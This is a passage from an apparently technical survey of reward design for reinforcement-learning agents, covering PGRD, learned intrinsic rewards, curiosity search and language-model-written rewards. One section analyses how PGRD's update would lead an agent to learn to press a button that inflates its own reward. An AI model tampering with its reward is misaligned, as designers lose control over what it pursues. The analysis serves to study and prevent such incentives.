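Potential-based shaping removes this incentive, but with some training methods it also keeps the bonus from helping the agent learn at all. Metoyer notes that GRPO, a method used to train such models, normalizes rewards within a group of sampled outputs. Suppose four answers to one prompt earn 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Undiscounted shaping with a potential of 0.5 at the prompt and zero at the end of every answer lowers each answer's total by 0.5. The average falls by the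 same amount, so the differences that drive learning don't change.

If all four answers are wrong, every difference in reward is zero with or without the shaping, so the model learns nothing when it needs help. Shaping could still affect learning if the algorithm gave credit to individual steps within an answer. When the algorithm scores only whole answers, a bonus has an effect only if it changes their totals, and the designer must then protect the task in another way, such as by phasing out the bonus.

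## Adaptive and fixed rewards compared across planning depths

Most of the agent rewards discussed so far came from a formula or from a search that finished before the agent's lifetime began. PGRD adjusts a planning agent's reward during the agent's lifetime. It can therefore be compared with a fixed-reward agent that has the same model and planning depth, first on objective return and then on computing time.

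### How PGRD changes a reward

Sorg and colleagues start from the fact that a planner turns a reward function into behaviour. The numbers that define the reward therefore also determine the policy, and a designer can train them with the methods that train a policy. The agent reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(i, o, a; θ) = θ₁φ₁(i, o, a) + θ₂φ₂(i, o, a) + …

Here o is the agent's observation, a is its action, and i is whatever the agent has stored about its past, such as when it last visited each place. PGRD learns only the weights θ.

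On each time step, the agent first plans with its present reward. T(o′ | o, a) is the probability that its model gives to observation o′ after action a, and b is the next action:

Q_d(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) × max Q_{d−1}(o′, b), with Q₀(o, a) = R(o, a)

θ and i stay fixed throughout this calculation. Depths here are one lower than in the corridor example, because a depth-0 agent already counts the reward for its next action. The corridor agent, which looked two steps ahead, would have depth 1 here.

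The agent then picks an action at random with probabilities given by a soft-max, which favours actions with higher scores:

µ(a) = exp(τQ(a)) / Σ exp(τQ(b))

A larger τ (tau) makes the choice less random. At τ = 100, which the foraging experiments used, an agent choosing between two actions picks the better one 73 per cent of the time if its value is 0.01 higher, and almost always if its value is 0.1 higher. PGRD needs this randomness because it makes the action probabilities change smoothly with the reward.

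Next, the agent works out how a small change in each weight would have changed the probability of the action it took. This calculation follows the same tree as the plan:

∇Q_d(o, a) = ∇R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) × ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b*)

where b* is the action that the planner would choose after o′. At depth 0, ∇Q is just the list of features. The soft-max then gives

∇log µ(a) = τ × [ ∇Q(a) − Σ µ(b)∇Q(b) ]

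The 2010 paper prints this formula without the weights µ(b), which Sorg includes in his thesis.

Finally, the agent receives the objective reward r and updates its weights:

z ← ξz + ∇log µ(a)

θ ← θ + α(rz − λθ)

The trace z is a fading record of how the weights influenced recent actions, and ξ (xi) sets how slowly it fades. The step size is α, and λ pulls the weights towards zero, though the experiments set λ to 0.

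The corridor shows one round of this. Suppose the agent gets a reward w for stepping right from cell 1, starting at w = 0.01, and let τ = 1, ξ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The agent looks two steps ahead and happens to walk straight to the food:

| Step right from | ∇log µ for w | Trace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cell 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Cell 2 | −0.26 | 0.55 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0.49 |

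The food gives r = 1, so w rises by 0.1 × 0.49, to about 0.059. The agent is now slightly more likely to move right from cell 0, although the food is still too far away for it to see. The entry for cell 2 is negative because a larger w makes the agent more likely to turn back there and collect w a second time instead of going on.

At depth 0 the planner does not use the model and scores each action by its reward alone. PGRD then becomes OLPOMDP, an earlier policy-gradient method by Peter Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter, and serves as the experiments' baseline without planning.

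Sorg and colleagues prove that PGRD settles at a stable point, typically a local optimum of the objective return, if the model is fixed and the step size shrinks over time. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover the experiments, because they used a constant step size α and in two of them the agent learned its model as it went.

### A reward that makes up for a wrong model

A rich enough reward can produce any policy that the soft-max allows, even when the planner's model is wrong. Let C(o, a) be the scores that would make the agent behave as the designer wants. Sorg and colleagues set

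R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a) × max C(o′, b)

This subtracts in advance whatever the planner will add for the future, so the final scores are exactly C once the planner adds it back. The same model appears in both calculations, so its errors cancel. This works only if the reward has a separate entry for every pair of observation and action.

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to food, and the right door leads back into the hall, but the agent's model swaps the two. Eating gives an objective reward of 1 and returns the agent to the hall. If the agent plans with the objective reward, with γ = 0.9 and unlimited depth, it scores the right door 4.74 and the left door 4.26, so it keeps choosing the right door and almost never eats.

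The designer wants the left door to score 1 and the right door 0, and can give eating a score of 1 as well:

| Action | Objective reward | Score wanted | Agent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Right door | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9 |
| Eat | 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 |

The agent still believes that the left door leads back to the hall. It now scores that door at 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, and the right door at −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0. It goes left and eats on every second step.

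This reward works by outweighing the model's predictions. Sorg describes an even more direct version, which gives 0 for the action the designer wants in each state and −1 for any other. A planner with that reward follows the designer's policy under any model, because the reward itself specifies which action to take. The theorem shows that a suitable reward exists, but the designer would have to know the right behaviour to write it down. PGRD has to find it by trial and error.

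### Four experiments

Each experiment compares PGRD with the same agent at α = 0, which keeps the reward fixed. Three of the experiments use the earlier world of three corridors and a worm, but add a separate action for eating and a 10 per cent chance that each move goes in a random direction. The researchers tested planning depths from 0 to 6 and picked the best α and ξ for each depth. Only the adaptive agents could benefit from this tuning.

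In the first experiment, the agent could see the worm and learned a correct model, which became quite accurate within about 1,500 steps. Both agents started with the objective reward. At every planning depth below 6, the adaptive agent earned significantly more than the fixed one. At depth 6 adaptation did not help, because the worm is never more than six steps away and the fixed-reward agent already behaves as well as possible. These results agree with the earlier search over reward weights at each depth, but here the agent found its reward within 5,000 steps of a single lifetime.

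The form of the reward affected how quickly the agent's return improved. One version had a separate entry for each pair of observation and action, 324 in all, and approached the best possible return at every depth. The other had only four features, which were the objective reward, a constant, and two bonuses for places and actions the agent had not tried recently. This second version reached the best return sooner at depths 3 to 5, but never reached it at depths 0 to 2, because such shallow planners can make little use of a general bonus for exploring.

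In the second experiment, the agent had a fixed model that omitted the walls between the corridors. Agents with the 324-entry reward eventually reached the best return at all depths, as the theorem suggests they could. But learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model, and deeper planning slowed it further. The depth-0 agent, which never used the model, learned fastest. Agents that started from the objective reward explored so poorly that the researchers used small random initial rewards instead.

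In the third experiment, the worm stayed hidden until the agent stood on it, so the agent's model again predicted food at corridor ends the agent had already emptied. Agents that kept the objective reward did worse when they planned than at depth 0. Adapting the compact reward helped a little at depth 0 and a lot at greater depths. A reward with a separate entry for each observation-action pair can represent any policy based on the current observation, but it did badly because the task requires remembering where the agent has already looked, and none of the entries depended on that.

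The fourth experiment used Acrobot, a two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip above a line. The agent had a perfect model, but it couldn't plan far enough ahead to find the best action in any state. Its reward had 13 weights, for the objective reward and for the arm's angles, speeds and height under each action. Adapting the reward raised the objective return at both planning depths tested, 0 and 6, and the adaptive agent did better at depth 6 than at depth 0. The best agents still averaged fewer than three successful swings per 1,000 steps.

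### Changing the reward or valuing the last state

Shannon's older remedy for limited planning depth adds an estimated value L(s) for each leaf, the last state of a simulated path. If L(s) equalled the best return obtainable from the leaf onwards, it would replace the missing part of the plan. Sorg, Singh and Lewis compared this method with a learned reward in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*.

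They first show that leaf values are equivalent to potential-based shaping. If the agent receives the shaping bonus γL(s′) − L(s) at every step of a path from s₀ to s_H, the terms in between cancel, as in the proof that shaping preserves the best policy. Because the path stops after H steps, two terms remain:

γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀)

The first is the discounted leaf value. The second is the same for every plan, because every plan starts in the agent's present state, so it can't affect which plan scores highest. ∎

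A general reward can also distinguish between paths that end in the same place. Suppose two plans lead from a hall to a garden, one through a kitchen and the other through a cellar. Any leaf value adds the same amount to both plans, but a penalty for entering the cellar affects only the second.

This extra freedom doesn't help a planner whose only fault is stopping too early, since the right leaf value already corrects that fault. It can help planners that also make errors during the search, as most practical ones do. Sparse Sampling, for example, saves time by simulating only a few random outcomes of each action, so its estimates are noisy. The highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. If two actions are each worth 0.5, but the planner independently estimates each at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal odds, the higher estimate averages 0.55.

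UCT, a method used in programs for Go and other games, simulates many complete paths and averages their returns, including those of early paths that contain poor moves. If an action leads to a narrow ledge beside a pit, the simulated agent may fall in on several early paths, which lowers the action's average even if a careful agent would always get across. A reward can correct the score at any step, whereas a leaf value only changes what the planner adds at the end of a path.

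The researchers tested both planners in Marble Maze, a five-by-five grid with eight pits. The start and goal are in opposite corners. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, and a pit sends it back to the start. They extended PGRD to both planners and used it to learn either a general reward or a set of leaf values. As another baseline, they learned leaf values with SARSA, which estimates the return from each state without accounting for how the planner will use the estimate.

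When agents planned using Sparse Sampling with two samples per action, and each move had a 20 per cent chance of going wrong, the general rewards beat both kinds of learned leaf value at each depth. Deeper planning also made leaf values less useful. An agent with the exact best return as its leaf value did better at depth 1 than at depth 3, because more sampling error built up in the deeper plan.

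The UCT experiment removed the random moves so that sampling noise couldn't explain the result. Agents with general rewards came close to the best possible behaviour at every depth up to 15. Agents with learned leaf values did better at depth 5 than at depth 15. At depth 5, leaf values that PGRD had tuned to the planner also beat leaf values set to the exact best return, which are ideal only for a planner that makes no other mistakes.

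The general reward in Marble Maze had an entry for every combination of state, action and next state, while the leaf values had one per state, so the reward might have performed better only because it had more parameters to adjust. In his thesis, Sorg controlled for this in Othello by giving both methods the same 64 features, one per square of the board. His agent simulated 100 paths before each move and played against a fixed UCT opponent with the same planning horizon.

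With a horizon of two moves, the general reward did no better than leaf values. With 16, it beat all the leaf values. With 32, it was statistically no better than the best leaf values found during training. Sorg suggests that 100 simulations were too few for either method to correct the errors on such long paths. The general reward therefore had an advantage only at the middle horizon, where paths were long enough for errors to accumulate but not so long that the errors dominated.

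### Counting the cost of adaptation

An adaptive agent has to compute gradients or try out rewards, and it could spend that time planning further ahead. Bratman and colleagues therefore distinguish two claims. Weak mitigation means that some reward makes a given agent earn more objective return than the objective reward does, however much work it takes to find. Strong mitigation compares two whole designs under the same limit on computing time per decision:

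best return of an adaptive agent within the limit > best return of a fixed-reward agent within the limit

Each design may use whatever planning depth it can afford. The fixed-reward agent can usually afford more, so this is a harder test.

The first experiment used a small foraging world of 15 squares, with poor food that never ran out at the end of each corridor and one rich item that moved whenever the agent ate it. The agents planned to depths from 3 to 11, and their scores covered 20,000 steps, including the time spent learning the reward. The adaptive agent scored higher when decisions took less than about 0.22 milliseconds. With more time per decision, the fixed-reward agent scored higher, and at depth 11 it behaved optimally. These times depend on the hardware and programs of 2012, but even on a faster computer, adaptation would stop helping once the agent had time to plan far enough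 ahead.

One of the features available to the adaptive agent's reward was the distance to the rich food, a useful hint that the fixed-reward agent didn't have. In the next two worlds, the researchers replaced it with a measure of how inaccurate the agent's model was, and adaptation still helped. These worlds used UCT, either with a model supplied by the designer or with one that the agent learned:

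| World | Model supplied | Model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Larger foraging world with pits | Adaptive agent wins below about 8 ms | Adaptive agent wins at every setting tested |
| The same with dark rooms, where the model is wrong | Adaptive agent wins below about 2 ms | Adaptive agent wins at every setting tested |
| Taxi | Adaptive agent wins below about 4 ms | Adaptive agent does badly |

Adaptive rewards had an advantage with learned models in the first two worlds, partly because a reward for exploring also gave the agent better data for its model.

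In the taxi world, the agent used a planner similar to UCT and had to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. A Q-learning critic chose among 36 simple rewards depending on the situation, which in effect gave the planner a series of nearby goals. An adaptive agent that looked for one reward to use everywhere failed, because no single reward helped much. When the planner also had to learn its model, the Q-learning critic failed too. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the critic's estimates of each reward's effect were wrong because the planner's behaviour kept changing as its model changed.

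The final experiment used Othello on six-by-six and eight-by-eight boards, against a fixed UCT opponent. The adaptive agent needed much more time for the same amount of planning, nearly twice as much with 500 simulated paths of 25 moves. With equal time per decision, it still scored higher on both boards because it could choose better moves with fewer and shorter simulations.

### Learned rewards for deeper networks and longer tasks

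All these rewards used features that a researcher had chosen. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) instead used a neural network to compute a bonus for each action from the last four screens of an Atari game. The original form of PGRD made the network's weights diverge. The researchers reduced the noise in PGRD's updates by subtracting the running average of the objective reward from r, so that only better-than-average rewards strengthened recent choices.

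The researchers trained a separate bonus for each of 25 games, for at most 5,000 plays or a million steps. UCT simulated 100 paths of 100 frames for each decision, using the game emulator as a perfect model. The learned bonus significantly raised the score in 18 games. Computing it increased the time per decision from about 200 to 300 milliseconds, so they also tested the fixed-reward planner with twice the depth or twice the number of paths, both of which took slightly longer than the adaptive agent. The adaptive agent beat the better of these two planners in 15 of the 18 games.

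| Game | Game score as reward | Learned bonus | Better of deeper and wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 60,353 | 99,728 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,154 |
| Up'n Down | 127,515 | 103,351 | 144,410 |

In Q*Bert, a character that steps off a pyramid falls for some time before losing a life, and the game score doesn't change during the fall. The network learned to penalize the step, so the planner no longer had to search as far as the end of the fall.

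This test falls between weak and strong mitigation. It counts the time the bonus takes during play but not the training time. A million decisions at 0.3 seconds each would take about 83 hours, which is worthwhile only if the agent will use the bonus for a long time.

A learner without a model can also have a short horizon, because its discount factor gives distant rewards almost no weight. *Reward Tweaking* gives an example in which one path has a reward of 0.5 at each of two steps, while another has 0 at the first step and 2 at the second. The second path has the higher total, but an agent with γ below 1/3 prefers the first. The method learns a substitute reward whose discounted sum ranks paths by their undiscounted totals.

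Such a reward exists for every γ above 0. The designer can divide the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discounting. With γ = 0.25, the reward of 2 becomes 8, which the agent discounts back to 2. But this reward depends on the time as well as the state, and it can become very large. In a task of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the last rewards would have to be multiplied by about 23,000.

At γ = 0, an agent counts only the first reward, so it may be unable to rank paths correctly. Suppose two paths share a first step and have total rewards of 2 and −1, while a third path starts with a different step and totals 1. The agent has to give the first two paths equal scores, so it can't place the third between them. A substitute reward could still lead it to take the best first step.

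The method compares recorded stretches of behaviour and trains the substitute reward so that stretches with a higher real total also get a higher discounted sum. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method raised the average score over five runs from about 3,200 to 3,400 (6 per cent) at a discount factor γ of 0.99, but it needed considerably more computation. It also improved the average at lower discount factors, though results varied more between runs. It did not prevent the instability that appeared when γ rose above 0.99.

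*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* considers the extreme case of a learner that looks only at its next reward. A teacher gives the worst action the lowest possible reward and every other action the highest, so the learner drops the worst action. The teacher then does the same to the next worst. Repeating this would leave only the best action, but the teacher has to know which actions are bad.

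Errors in a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, can grow with planning depth. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error in a predicted return. The part due to errors in predicted states can grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the depth could quadruple it. The part due to the reward model's own errors grows in proportion to the number of steps. This is a worst case, and *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that simulating far enough to reach the target still improved control with a learned model, though by less than with exact dynamics.

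*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tested a learned planning cost that estimates how reachable the goal is. With the published objective, the success rate was 94 per cent at a goal offset of 25 but only 26 per cent at an offset of 100. With the learned cost, it was 98 per cent at both. But with another version of the world model, whose predictions drifted further from real states, the learned cost succeeded 34 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a simpler cost based on position. Training the learned cost on the model's own predictions had narrowed this gap but not closed it. Under PGRD's theorem, some reward can cancel a model's errors, but this learned cost did not.

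*Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) reports that changing the reward directly during training can also harm the world model, which has to unlearn the old reward and learn the new one. The researchers wanted to add a reward for smooth control partway through training, so they had the model learn that reward from the start but applied it only after the agent had become proficient.

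The problem doesn't arise when the model predicts only what happens in the world and the planner calculates reward separately. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) notes that such a planner can use the same model for different rewards without adaptation. PGRD's planner has this structure, so its reward can change on every step without making the model outdated.

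### Whether PGRD would favour tampering

PGRD's planner uses the same weights θ for every step it simulates and doesn't predict that θ will change. This is the indifferent form of current-reward planning, so the planner has no incentive to cause, prevent or steer an update.

The update has no such restriction. It multiplies r by the trace, so it strengthens whatever choices came shortly before a high value of r. In the experiments, the simulator supplied r and the agent couldn't alter it. If the agent could alter it, the update would favour tampering. This is an inference from the algorithm that none of the experiments tested.

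Suppose that in the corridor with the button, the agent has its novelty bonus, a press sets r to 10, and PGRD can adjust a separate reward for pressing, which starts at zero. In cell 0, stepping right scores 0.19 and pressing scores 0.09, so with τ = 100 the agent presses there about once in 22,000 decisions.

When the agent presses by accident, ∇log µ for the pressing reward is about 100, because the action was so unlikely. With α = 0.0003, within the range that Sorg and colleagues tested, the reward for pressing rises by 0.0003 × 10 × 100 = 0.3. Pressing twice now scores 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.57, while stepping right and then pressing scores 0.37. After that single accident, the agent will press almost every time, even though it never planned to change its reward.

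Current-reward planning doesn't prevent this, because the next plan uses the new reward. The designer would have to measure r somewhere the agent can't reach, or stop adjusting the reward before the agent gets access to the button.

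## Whether learned rewards work in deep networks and carry over to new tasks

PGRD works because a planner turns its reward directly into actions. In most agents with deep neural networks, a reward affects behaviour only by changing the network's weights over many updates, so a method for learning the reward has to account for how the agent learns from it.

### A reward network inside a learning agent

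Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, gave an agent a policy network with parameters θ and a reward network with parameters η (eta). The reward network computes an intrinsic reward for each state and action. The policy learns from the sum of this intrinsic reward and the task reward, which is the objective reward here. The reward network learns from the task reward alone.

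After an action a in state s, the inner update changes the policy's parameters to

θ′ = θ + α × (G_task + λ × G_int) × ∇log π(a | s)

G_task and G_int are the discounted totals of the two rewards from that step onwards, λ (lambda) is the weight of the intrinsic reward, and α is the step size. Without the λ term, this is the ordinary policy-gradient update.

The outer update then moves η in the direction that would have raised the task return. The reward network doesn't choose actions, so η can affect the task return only through θ′. By the chain rule,

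∂(task return)/∂η = ∂(task return)/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂η

The second factor comes from the inner update, in which η appears only inside G_int:

∂θ′/∂η = α × λ × ∂G_int/∂η × ∇log π(a | s)

Estimating the first factor directly would take a new episode with the updated policy π′. To save experience, the researchers reuse the old episode and correct for the mismatch by dividing by the old policy's probability for the action:

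∂(task return)/∂θ′ ≈ G_task × ∇π′(a | s) / π(a | s)

Suppose an agent of this kind stands in cell 3 of the corridor, one step from the food, and the episode ends after its next step. Its probability of stepping right is 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a single number that starts at 0. The intrinsic reward for stepping right is η, which also starts at 0. Let λ = 1 and α = 0.5. The agent steps right, eats the food, and receives a task reward of 1.

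| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability of stepping right | 1/(1 + e⁰) | 0.5 |
| ∇log π for that step | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New θ | 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0) × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| New probability of stepping right | 1/(1 + e^−0.25) | 0.562 |
| Effect of η on the new θ | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Effect of the new θ on the task return | 1 × (0.562 × 0.438)/0.5 | 0.492 |
| Effect of η on the task return | 0.492 × 0.25 | 0.123 |

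With an outer step size of 1, η rises to 0.123. The next time the agent eats from this cell, its combined reward is 1.123 instead of 1, so its policy changes about 12 per cent more. In a world this small, the learned reward only speeds up learning that would have happened with the task reward alone. In a longer task, it can also reward early steps that lead to a later task reward.

If the agent had stepped left and earned nothing, G_task would have been 0 and η would not have changed. Unlike a novelty bonus, the method in this simple form can't lead an agent to a reward it has never reached.

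### Atari games and simulated robots

The 2018 experiments added the learned reward to two algorithms that were standard at the time. The first was A2C (advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method that compares each return with a learned estimate. Over 50 million steps per game, the agents with the learned reward outscored plain A2C in all 15 Atari games, and in nine of them the improvement was more than 10 per cent on a scale based on human scores.

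The comparison was biased towards the learned reward, though. For each game, the researchers tried six values of λ with four values of another weight and plotted the best result, but they ran plain A2C only with its default settings. Even if the choice among these 24 combinations had no effect on the score, the best of 24 noisy averages would typically lie about 1.9 standard errors above the true score. The researchers also gave another set of A2C agents a small constant bonus for staying alive, which they had tuned on only two games. The learned reward beat this bonus in 13 of the 15 games.

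The second set of experiments is more convincing because the researchers did not tune the method for each task. They trained PPO agents to control five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and made the tasks harder by giving the agents the accumulated task reward only every 20 steps. Over ten runs of a million steps each, the learned reward significantly improved performance for four robots and reduced it for the fifth, the four-legged Ant.

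Zheng and colleagues also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone. On three robots, these agents did about as well as agents trained on both rewards. They did better on HalfCheetah and worse on Hopper. A constant bonus for staying alive couldn't have trained them to move forward. The task reward affected these policies only by training the reward network, which had evidently learned much of what the task required.

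In both comparisons, the agents took the same number of environment steps but did not use the same computing time. Learning the reward adds a reward network and a second value estimate, and a designer could instead use the extra computation for a larger policy or more training.

### One reward for many lifetimes

The 2018 outer update also measures only how one policy update affects the return within an episode, so exploration gets no credit if it raises the return only in later episodes. Zheng, Oh and colleagues addressed this in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) by learning one reward function over many lifetimes. Each lifetime starts with a random policy and a new task, and contains many episodes. The policy learns only from the intrinsic reward. Only the reward function passes to the next lifetime, and the outer update adjusts it to raise the task reward over the whole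 lifetime.

The reward function is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from everything that has happened in the lifetime. It can therefore give different rewards for the same step before and after a discovery. The researchers tested it in four small grid worlds:

| World | What the agent doesn't know | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Where an invisible goal lies | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight back to it |
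| Random ABC | The values of objects A, B and C | Trying A and C once each, then returning to the better one, and always avoiding B |
| Key-Box | The values of three boxes that need a key | Collecting the key before going to a box |
| Non-stationary ABC | That A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Giving up the current favourite a few episodes before the swap |

In Empty Rooms, bonuses for visit counts and prediction error kept agents exploring after they had found the goal. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once the agent found the goal, because every lifetime in its training had exactly one goal. In Key-Box, agents with only the task reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost optimally.

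Random ABC shows why the outer objective has to cover more than one episode. The value of A is uniformly random between −1 and 1, and the value of C between 0 and 0.5. A averages 0 and C averages 0.25, so an agent maximizing reward in the current episode alone should always take C. Trying A instead lowers the expected reward in that episode by 0.25. But once the agent knows both values, it can take the better object, which is worth about 0.40 on average, for the rest of its 50 episodes. When the researchers replaced the lifetime objective with an episodic one, the learned rewards did worse in Random ABC and in two of the other worlds. Removing the history from the reward network's input hurt performance even more.

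Even the lifetime objective has a fairly short horizon. A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so the method differentiates through five and uses a learned estimate for the rest. The outer discount factor is 0.99 per step, which gives a reward 100 steps later a weight of 0.37 and a reward 1,000 steps later a weight of 0.00004. A span of 100 steps covers at least ten episodes in the ABC worlds, where an episode lasts at most ten steps, but may cover only one in Empty Rooms.

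### Transfer to new bodies and new learning methods

Zheng and colleagues then gave the Random ABC reward to agents unlike those that had trained it. Some had their controls reversed, so the action for left moved them right. Others had four extra actions for moving diagonally. A third group learned by Q-learning instead of policy gradients. The reward helped all three groups because it depended on the states an agent reached, not on which action took it there.

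The researchers compared the learned reward with two ways of transferring a policy. MAML learns a starting policy that adapts after a few updates, and RL² learns a recurrent policy that adapts through its memory. With the original controls, RL² did better than the learned reward because its agents already knew how to move around, while agents trained with the learned reward started from a random policy and took longer to improve. With reversed controls, both transferred policies did badly, but the learned reward still helped new agents learn.

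These tests changed the agent and the effects of its actions but kept the same room and objects, so they don't show that a reward learned in one kind of task would help in another. A stricter test uses a task that played no part in choosing the reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) does this with one held-out grid world.

Training the reward also takes many environment steps. The researchers made 200,000 outer updates, each using 64 parallel lifetimes and five policy updates. A policy update in Random ABC uses four steps, so the total is about 256 million steps, although one lifetime in that world lasts at most 500. The agents that learned from the task reward or from a hand-designed bonus had no such prior training. RL² did, and it performed better as long as the controls stayed the same.

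*Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) uses a different outer objective, adjusting the intrinsic reward to reduce the distance between the motivation behind it and the motivation behind the task reward.

### Searching for curiosity programs

A reward network has a fixed input format, so a network trained on images of a grid cannot take a robot's joint angles as input. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by searching for short programs that compute an intrinsic reward. Each program combines up to seven operations, such as a neural network, a memory of recent states or a measure of distance. When the program runs in a new environment, it creates networks of the right size and trains them there, so only the code carries over.

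The search covered about 52,000 distinct programs. The researchers first scored programs by how many cells an agent visited in a grid world, stopped unpromising runs early, and predicted which programs were worth trying. These shortcuts let them run only half of the programs, which took the equivalent of 13 days on a single graphics processor.

The best program had just five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows, then rewards the agent when the predictions for two successive states differ greatly. Most of the other leading programs were variants of it.

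Alet and colleagues next combined the bonus with the task reward, using a formula found by a second search. It gives the bonus most of the weight at the start of the agent's life and shifts the weight to the task reward by the end. The table shows the range of average rewards for three groups of programs on two simulated robots:

| Intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
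| Best 16 programs from the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published curiosity methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

These ranges cover one standard deviation around each mean, and each program had only two runs. The programs found by the search matched the work of human researchers but didn't clearly beat it. The transfer is more impressive, because the programs were selected in a grid world with images and then worked on robots with entirely different inputs and actions. The formula for combining the rewards came from a search in the Lunar Lander game, so Lunar Lander wasn't a fully independent test, but Ant and Hopper were.

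### Learning the update instead of the reward

A designer can also keep the reward fixed and learn the rule the agent uses to learn from it. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced such a rule, a network called Learned Policy Gradient. According to *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), the network works backwards from the end of an episode. At each step it takes in the reward, the probability of the chosen action and some of the agent's predictions, and outputs targets for the policy and the predictions. The predictions have no fixed meaning, so outer learning can discover something more useful to predict than the usual estimate of future reward. The 2020 paper reports that the learned rule beat A2C in most of the environments it was trained in.

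*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale. The researchers trained one rule, Disco57, with a population of agents in 57 Atari games, then tested it unchanged on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They trained a second rule, Disco103, on those two collections as well as the Atari games. They also tested both rules in Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither had been trained on. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and training on more environments improved them.

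These results show that outer learning can produce something general when it draws on many varied environments. The agents still pursue the designer's reward, though, so the results don't show that an agent benefits from a different one. The lifetime rewards of 2019 were each learned in a single small world, and nobody has shown that they generalize as broadly. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a severe lack of comparisons between methods for learning such algorithms, which makes it hard to judge which component of an agent is best to learn.

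### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, much of the work on automated reward design has used language models that write the reward as code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the environment's source code, without the reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the researchers trained a policy on each with PPO and scored it by the task's own measure of success. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, with a record of how the value of each of its parts had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

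GPT-4 revises the reward between training runs, so each agent's reward stays fixed while it learns. The scheme still addresses a form of the optimal reward problem, with the language model replacing the outer gradient. It also accounts for longer-term effects of a reward than the gradient methods do, because every score reflects a complete training run.

The comparison covered 29 simulated robot tasks, each with a reward written by researchers who designed the task. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the human ones on 83 per cent of the tasks (24 of 29), with an average normalized improvement of 52 per cent. According to their more detailed account, the 24 include ties. Eureka's rewards did worse on the other five tasks, all of which required a pair of robot hands.

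Eureka produced better rewards in two rounds of 16 candidates than in one round of 32, so revision helped even with the same number of attempts. Removing the record of each reward component lowered the average normalized score by 28.6 per cent on the nine tasks tested. Starting the search from a human-written reward worked better than either that reward alone or the usual Eureka search. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

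Later work confirms part of the result with other tasks and algorithms. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, ran Eureka with GPT-5 and a different learning algorithm. They compared it with human-written rewards and with their own method, Reward Design Agent, in which the language model also watches videos of the trained robot. The table gives the success rate and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the behaviour matched the written instructions:

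| Reward | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Match, tabletop | Success, 4 humanoid tasks | Match, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Other results are less consistent. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), language models wrote rewards for a racing game, and some of the resulting agents beat GT Sophy, Sony's expert-level agent. All ten searches produced a valid agent when people gave feedback between rounds, but only three did without it, most likely because the cars in the other seven spent too long in collisions or off the track. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) compared a newer method with Eureka on 20 tasks. The newer method did better on nine, equally well on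 five and slightly worse on six.

### The number of training runs

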